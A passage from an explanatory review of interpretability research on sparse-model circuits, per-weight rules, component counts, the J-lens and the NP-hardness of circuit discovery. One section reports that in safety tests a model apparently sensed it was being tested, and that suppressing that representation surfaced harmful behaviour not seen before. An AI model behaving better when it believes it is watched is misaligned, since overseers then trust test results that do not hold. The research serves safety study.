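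Normalisation may be partly responsible. A transformer rescales its residual stream to a standard size before each layer uses it. Suppose 20 nodes each contribute 0.1 towards the right answer, in a stream with a total size of 10. After rescaling, their combined contribution is 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2. If a circuit keeps only two of the nodes and the stream shrinks to a size of 1, their contribution is still 0.2 ÷ 1 = 0.2, so the two nodes appear to contribute as much as all 20 did. When the researcher fixed the scale at its original value, the circuits became much larger. They also generalised better in a larger model, but worse in a smaller one.

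### Replies to the critique

The fellowship researcher blamed the search for circuits and left open whether sparse training itself is promising. The replication also differed from OpenAI's procedure by setting unused nodes to zero instead of to their average activation, because this gave smaller circuits. The researcher later thought that averages might have been more faithful, though the circuit for choosing a pronoun would then have needed about 100 nodes. The nonsense circuit is therefore a strong reason to be wary of such searches, but it doesn't test OpenAI's exact method.

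Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits were not fully faithful. They found that circuits had much more trouble passing a stricter test, in which an unused node can be replaced with any value it takes on real text. They argued that fixing unused nodes at their averages instead was unlikely to make a circuit look better than it was. They also pointed out that deleting a circuit from the full model ruined the model's performance. This shows that the model needs those nodes, but they could still play a different role there than in the circuit. The bracket experiment is better evidence, because the researchers used the circuit to predict a mistake and then found it in the full model.

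One reader replied that searching through enough scrap metal will turn up a usable screw, but that the screw's shape is still informative. We also need to know whether the network was using the circuit before the search. A researcher who works on parameter decomposition suggested testing circuits with random or adversarial removals instead of switching off everything outside the circuit.

Zhang also required each circuit to reproduce the model's own decisions, including its mistakes, and prevented normalisation from amplifying the remaining nodes beyond their original scale. Without this limit on normalisation, circuits from pruned models looked smaller than they should have. The 16-fold advantage of OpenAI's sparse models comes from a search without these safeguards, so a stricter comparison might reduce it.

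### Later sparse models

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, found further difficulties in comparing circuits across models trained to predict the next step of a logical proof. Their models have about 416 million weights, roughly as many as OpenAI's standard design, but only 25 to 90 per cent of them are zero. When 75 per cent are zero, about 104 million nonzero weights remain.

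Sheng and Fu compared the ten highest-scoring attention heads in the circuits of a dense and a sparse model and found that the overlap was high. But many heads had tied scores, and the overlap fell sharply when the researchers broke the ties at random. The connections between components overlapped little, sometimes hardly more than expected by chance. Whether the two models appear to share a circuit therefore depends on how the overlap is measured.

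More encouragingly, some components appeared in circuits for proofs that combine several rules but not in the circuits for the individual rules. Removing these components from a sparse model made it worse at the combined proofs but largely preserved its performance on the simpler ones. But the proofs are artificial and narrow, so the experiment does not show that a sparse model with 100 million nonzero weights would remain readable on ordinary text.

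Other researchers restrict activations instead of weights. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model whose MLP layers keep only their strongest activations, and reports that most of its neurons have a single clear meaning. A moderate increase in width can make up for the lost performance. In *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025), Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues trained small models with a mechanism that let through only the most relevant neurons and attention units, then removed the mechanism. The models had more localised circuits, although their activations were less sparse overall. Neither method limits how many weights lead into a neuron, so a neuron with a clear meaning may still have thousands of connections to explain.

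### A rule for each weight

A circuit explains how some weights behave on one task, but the same weights may do something else on other text. Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim tried to interpret single weights across all the text a model handles. Their standard was to write a short program that correctly predicts when a given weight matters, according to *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026).

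Their July 2026 paper, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, automates the search for such programs. For each weight, the procedure is as follows:

1. Set the weight to zero and find the places in a large body of text where the model's predictions change most.
2. Show these places to another language model and ask it for 100 candidate rules, such as "the current token is a two-digit number". Each rule is a short Python function that can look at nearby tokens.
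3. For each rule, restore the weight only where the rule holds, and measure the loss.
4. Restore the weight only where the rule does not hold, and measure the loss again.
5. Test the best rule on new text.

The third step gives the recovery score, the share of the damage that disappears when the weight is active only where the rule holds:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored by the rule − original loss) ÷ (loss without the weight − original loss).

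The inverse score uses the same formula but restores the weight only where the rule doesn't hold. Suppose the original loss is 2.0000 nats and removing the weight raises it to 2.0010. If restoring the weight only where the rule holds lowers the loss to 2.0001, the recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.0009, the inverse is 0.1. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim count a weight as interpretable if its recovery is at least 0.75, its inverse is at most 0.25 and the rule holds for at most half of all tokens.

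The limit of half matters because a rule that held for every token would restore the weight completely and explain nothing. A random rule that holds for 40 per cent of tokens would have a recovery of about 0.4 and an inverse of about 0.6, so it would fail.

They applied the method to a random sample of nonzero weights from OpenAI's sparse model, two models from the replication, and Pythia-70m, the smallest of these public controls. To be included in the strictest count, a weight also had to score clearly higher on new text than an uninterpretable weight would, after allowing for chance differences between samples.

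| Model | Text | Robustly interpretable nonzero weights |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | Python code | 15.0% |
| Sparse model from the replication | Simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model from the replication | Simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | General text | 0.4% |

The conference abstract of *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* gives higher figures, 17 to 35 per cent for sparse models and 5 to 9 per cent for dense ones. These match the shares of weights that passed a single check on new text. Another version of the abstract gives 12 to 31 per cent for sparse models. That range cannot be the robust rates either, because one of those is 9.6 per cent, so it apparently also counts weights before the stricter test discards unreliable rules.

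The two story models offer the fairest comparison because they were trained on the same kind of text, but part of the gap between them may still reflect how much each weight matters. Removing one weight from a dense model usually has a tiny effect, which is hard to distinguish from noise. When Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim scored each weight on ten separate samples of new text, 85 to 90 per cent of the variation between weights was stable in the sparse models, compared with only 47 per cent in Pythia-70m.

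The percentages also depend on which language model proposes the rules. Replacing it changed the share of interpretable weights by up to about 30 percentage points. Stronger models found more, but the ranking of the four networks stayed the same, so the rates are better for comparing networks than for estimating how much of any one network people can understand. The pair add that zero weights need no explanation, so most weights in a sparse model can be counted as explained. But only the nonzero weights contribute to the model's output, and most of those lack a reliable rule.

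### Nine weights into a digit neuron

The rules can reveal detail that isn't visible from a neuron's activation alone. One neuron in OpenAI's sparse model responds mainly to numbers, and someone who looked only at its activation would probably call it a digit detector. The method assigned a separate rule to each of the neuron's nine nonzero incoming weights. Some weights mattered for single digits, others for two- or three-digit numbers, and others for digits in general. A few had effects so small that their rules may not mean much.

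A neuron in the sparse story model that responds to verbs of speaking has more varied inputs. Among its 20 most influential incoming weights, six positive ones matter on words like "said" and "whispered". Three negative ones matter on words like "thought" and "believed", and keep the neuron from responding to verbs of thinking. Another weight matters on the word "as". Its recovery was 1.22 and its inverse −0.22, so the model did better with this weight active only on "as" than with it active everywhere. Because the weight is slightly harmful on other words, it resembles an interference weight.

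Some weights need rules that use earlier tokens. One weight in the quotation-mark circuit makes the model less likely to close a string too early. A rule based only on the current token scored −0.98, because the same mark can open or close a string. Allowing the rule to use up to eight earlier tokens raised the score to 0.83. Python rules about nearby tokens still can't express ideas such as "this phrase refers to a person", so the method may reject a weight that has a clear purpose.

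Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim stress that their rules predict when a weight matters, not what it computes. For example, a rule about two-digit numbers identifies the tokens on which one of the digit neuron's weights affects the predictions, but it doesn't explain what information the weight passes on, how the neuron combines it with the other eight inputs, or what later layers do with the result.

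## How much is understood in large models, and must every weight be explained?

Researchers have applied interpretability methods to models with billions of parameters, but they have usually explained a smaller part of larger models. The table lists some of the most complete results alongside some from much larger models. The percentages measure different things, so they can't be ranked.

| Model | What researchers explained | How far the explanation goes |
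|---|---|---|
| Addition transformer, 227,000 parameters | The algorithm for its only task | Formulas for 433 of 512 neurons left the loss almost unchanged |
| Goodfire's language model, 67 million parameters | 24 weight matrices, split into parts (VPD) | With random removals of unneeded parts, the loss matched 27% of the original training |
| OpenAI's weight-sparse model | When single weights matter | Reliable rules for 15% of the nonzero weights sampled |
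| Llama-2-7B | One super weight | Part of its role, marking the first token |
| Qwen-3-8B | One weight matrix, split into parts (ASPD) | 57% on an odd-one-out test, where guessing scores 20% |
| Bloom-176B | Where it stores the names of company bosses | 15% accuracy without those weights, 87% without random ones |
| GPT-4 | Features in the activations of one layer | The loss matched 10% of the original training |
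| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Steps behind the answers to single prompts | The features had a reconstruction error of 21.7% |

Only the first explanation covers nearly everything its model does, and that model performs only one task. The work on GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku describes activations and leaves most of the models' own weights unexplained.

### Counting the components behind a prediction

A complete account may be unnecessary if each prediction depends on only a few parts of the model. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, counted those parts in eighteen language models with up to 7 billion parameters. Oskin had trained six of them, and other people had released the other twelve. The count treats each MLP neuron and each coordinate of an attention head's values as a component. A component adds a multiple of a fixed vector to the residual stream, so its direct effect on the predicted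 token's logit is easy to calculate:

contribution = activation × (the component's write vector · the direction that raises the token's logit).

Many contributions are negative, and most of the positive and negative ones cancel. The number of components needed to account for most of a prediction therefore depends on whether we keep the signs. Suppose two components contribute +5 each, 100 contribute +1 each and another 100 contribute −1 each. The net contribution is 10, and the two largest components are enough to reach 90 per cent of it. If we ignore the signs, the total is 210, and reaching 90 per cent takes 181 components. The last column of the table gives the median counts for a model that Oskin trained with the design of GPT-2 small, which has 46,080 components.

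| What counts as the total | Total in the example | Needed for 90% in the example | Needed for 90% in Oskin's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net contribution | 10 | 2 | 53 |
| Positive contributions only | 110 | 91 | 11,974 |
| All contributions, ignoring signs | 210 | 181 | 23,971 |

Oskin argues that the net sum is the right total because the cancelling contributions are a side effect of moving information through the network. But in the example, removing ten of the +1s would lower the logit as much as removing both +5s, so the arithmetic alone can't establish that the small contributions don't matter.

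Oskin therefore removed components and ran the model again. Removing the 13 largest contributors was typically enough to change the prediction, but 27 per cent of predictions did not change under any removal of this kind. Removing the same number of random components rarely changed the prediction. The logit fell only about half as much as the contributions implied, because the remaining components partly compensated, as they did in the work on self-repair.

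A further test kept a few components at the position where the model makes its prediction and set all the others there to zero. Eight components chosen by a search were typically enough to produce the same token, while eight chosen at random failed in all 115 predictions. In the twelve released models, the typical number ranged from two to sixteen, and it was two in both models with 7 billion parameters.

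However, two components do not explain a prediction by a model of that size. Everything at earlier positions still ran normally, so much of the computation could have happened there. The search was also given the answer in advance, and switching off the other components removed support for competing tokens. Goodfire's six-part circuit for "her" had the same weakness. When Oskin started the search from a different set of components, a fifth of the resulting pairs of circuits shared no components.

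The abstract's description of the counts as "dozens" is also too simple. Across the twelve released models, the median number of components needed for 90 per cent of the net ranged from 31 in OPT-125M to 330 in Mistral 7B, and it was above 100 in seven of them. These figures come only from predictions to which the model gave a probability of at least 0.3. Predictions with lower probabilities involved more components.

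The counts are much larger when they include the components that supply the main contributors with their inputs. Tracing these inputs back to the start of the network involved between 1 and 3 per cent of all components in the released models, and 736 components in Oskin's GPT-2-sized model. Each of those 736 has 768 weights that read from the residual stream and 768 that write to it, so a single prediction involves about 1.1 million weights. Most of the components in the smallest sufficient circuits appeared in only one of the circuits Oskin found, so explaining one prediction helps little in explaining the next.

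Oskin could label the outputs of about 48 per cent of the components in this model, based on the tokens they help to predict. Inputs were harder to label. Predictions from a neuron's weights were much better than chance for the eight tokens that activate it most, but worse than chance for a list of 256.

The remaining components still contributed. In a typical layer, a linear map of the incoming residual stream, the same for every text, accounted for 74 per cent of what the layer added, measured by length, or about 55 per cent by squared length, the usual measure of reconstruction error. When Oskin replaced one layer's output with the map's, the model usually still predicted the same token. If other models work this way, a single description may cover much of what many weights do together, and nobody would need to explain them one at a time.

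### Learning about a model without explaining its weights

Researchers can also learn a lot about a large model without explaining any of its weights. In July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. The lens translates the residual stream in the middle of a model into a list of words the model is inclined to output, immediately or later in the text.

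An older tool, the logit lens, multiplies the residual stream by the unembedding matrix as if the middle layer were the last one. This often gives nonsense, because later layers change how the stream represents information. The J-lens corrects for the average effect of those layers. Anthropic's researchers calculated how a small change to the stream at one layer shifts the final layer, at the same position and all later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts. This gives one matrix J for each layer:

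word scores = softmax(unembedding matrix × normalised(J × activation)).

Suppose the vector for "cat" is (1, 0), the vector for "dog" is (0, 1) and the activation is (1, 0). The logit lens reads the activation as "cat". But if the later layers, on average, turn the first coordinate into the second, the J-lens reads it as "dog".

The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply". While the model wrote the numbers, the lens gave high scores to "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. In safety tests, the lens sometimes gave high scores to "fake" and "fictional", as if the model had detected that it was being tested. Removing those representations could bring out harmful behaviour not seen before. When the researchers suppressed everything the lens can detect, the model still wrote fluently but had trouble with more complex reasoning.

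The safety tests show why this kind of knowledge is useful, since a developer who saw only the model's answers might have trusted it too much. But J averages the effects of all the later weights into one matrix, so it can't show what any individual weight does. Most of the model's features also lie outside what the lens detects. The researchers call the lens approximate and incomplete. It can only find concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the model.

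*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* argues that we should expect something like a global workspace in any model that solves problems in several steps, because the model has to keep intermediate results in the residual stream. The discovery would still matter, because someone trying to read a model's reasoning would want to look there. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports a test in which the lens seemed to do well at 7 of 11 layers, but its top-ranked words came from a list of only nine, all generic filler. The replicators traced these words to a few dimensions with unusually large activations. GPT-2 is a much older and weaker model than Sonnet 4.5, and the replicators describe several mistakes of their own, so the failure is weak evidence about the results on Claude.

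### The case for a complete account

Some researchers want more than this, and Olah's comparison of weights with compiled code suggests why. A programmer who has recovered a program's source code can work out what it will do with an input nobody has tried, and can change one function without disturbing the rest. Small networks offer some evidence that the same is possible for weights. Researchers used the bracket circuit to predict a mistake, and an edit changed how Goodfire's model completes emoticons.

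A complete account would also help to show that a model lacks some dangerous mechanism. A tool that explains 90 per cent of a network might find such a mechanism, but if it did not, the mechanism could still be in the other 10 per cent.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives further reasons to interpret models in an April 2025 essay. Some laws require companies to explain automated decisions. Models can predict patterns in DNA and proteins that biologists don't understand, and interpretability could turn those predictions into biological knowledge. It might also help us judge whether an AI system is sentient. He hopes for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Doctors can find a tumour on an MRI scan without explaining every cell, so even this goal may not require explaining every weight.

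Nobody has a complete account of any large model, but companies and governments have to decide now which models to trust. A partial account may be wrong as well as incomplete, and the errors can be hard to notice, as with the pronoun circuits that failed when both names had the same gender.

### The pragmatic alternative

Neel Nanda, who led the study that explained the addition transformer almost completely, now runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. In late 2025, the team announced that it had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team says it now chooses problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe and measures its progress on proxy tasks, which are tests researchers can run on today's models that stand in for the problems they ultimately care about.

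*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt or reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Two other simple methods are probing, which uses a small classifier to detect some property from a model's activations, and steering, which adds a chosen vector to the activations to change the model's behaviour. The paper recommends designing something more complicated only when these methods fail. It still leaves room for curiosity-driven research, but advises setting a time limit and checking the results on a proxy task.

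In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) drew on Anthropic's work on whether a Claude Sonnet model can tell that it is being tested, in which simple steering was more effective than complex methods. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, said in his introduction that the most ambitious vision of interpretability was "probably dead". In the interview, Nanda called probes "a really simple, really boring technique" that works, and argued for using a range of methods that each add some confidence.

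*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to judging interpretability tools by whether they improve a chosen measure. It describes the older approach as a long-term bet that real understanding will bring benefits nobody can specify in advance. A proxy task can only measure benefits that researchers have already thought of.

Proxy tasks can also mislead. Suppose researchers train a probe to detect lies, and most of the lies in their examples are about money. The probe could score well by detecting mentions of money, and miss lies about other things. An account of how the model produces lies might reveal the mistake. Testing the probe on more varied examples might also reveal it and would take far less work, but only if someone suspected that money was the problem.

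The two camps overlap. Nanda co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) with Bushnaq and Heimersheim, who have since worked on explaining individual weights and parts of weight matrices. The DeepMind team argues only that more researchers who share its goals should work pragmatically, which is compatible with a few groups continuing to study whole networks.

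### Doubts about the whole programme

Others doubt that studying a network from its smallest parts upwards will ever succeed. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) wrote that years of effort had failed to provide insight into how AI behaves, and blamed a flawed assumption at the foundation of the field. They cited a recent change of direction at Google DeepMind. The newsletter version of their essay calls this a retreat from mechanistic interpretability, but the AI Frontiers version describes a much smaller retreat, from sparse autoencoders only.

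Their verdict was too harsh even in May 2025, because researchers had already explained how networks do modular addition and detect curves, and how Claude 3.5 Haiku produces some of its answers. But this doesn't show that the same methods can explain a whole large model. Lillicrap and Kording give a more serious reason for doubt, which is that a network's knowledge may not be compressible. The results from large models don't refute this.

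Doubt about whether large models can be understood is strongest if understanding requires a human-readable explanation of every weight. It is weaker if we only need to know how certain mechanisms work, or if software can store and search an explanation too long for anyone to read. Software would still need a way to find the relevant mechanisms in a very large network.

### Why finding the smallest circuit is hard

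Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how much computation this search requires. One of their problems starts with an MLP, a single input and a size limit. The task is to find a circuit within that limit that gives the same output as the full network on that input when the rest of the network is turned off, or to report that none exists.

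Testing every combination of components is infeasible. Oskin's GPT-2-sized model has 46,080 components, and there are about 5 × 10³² ways to choose eight of them. At a billion tests per second, checking them all would take more than a million times the age of the universe.

Adolfi and colleagues prove that many versions of the problem are NP-hard, so no algorithm, even one that avoids most of those tests, can solve every case in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size, unless P = NP. Most computer scientists think P = NP is false. Limiting the network to a few layers doesn't remove the difficulty. For many of these versions, even finding an approximate answer with a guaranteed accuracy is intractable.

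A circuit that matches the network on known inputs may not match it on every possible input, and problems involving these two kinds of circuit provably differ in difficulty. This distinction helps explain why a circuit can look faithful in an experiment and then fail on new text.

The proofs concern the worst case, so an algorithm could fail on specially constructed networks and still work well on trained ones. Adolfi and colleagues reply that too little is known about interpretability problems to assume that real cases are easier, and that experiments so far suggest they are not. Their theorems are about MLPs, which are a large part of every transformer.

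Some less demanding problems are easy to solve. Adolfi and colleagues define a quasi-minimal circuit as one that works and contains at least one known neuron whose removal would break it. Such circuits are easy to find. Suppose a network has a million neurons in a fixed order, and it works with all of them on and fails with all of them off. We test it with only the first half on. If it works, we next try the first quarter, and if it fails, the first three-quarters. After about 20 such tests, we have a circuit that works but fails without its last neuron. This circuit could still contain nearly the whole network, including many unnecessary neurons, so it may be no easier to read.

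Approximate searches can do much better than that in practice, but without guarantees. Oskin's search usually needed only a few dozen runs of a 12-layer model to find a small circuit. In a 24-layer model, it still worked for most predictions but failed for some even with ten times as many runs. In Qwen2.5 7B, it succeeded on 32 of 60 predictions. Oskin describes the circuit sizes as upper bounds because the search might have missed a smaller circuit.
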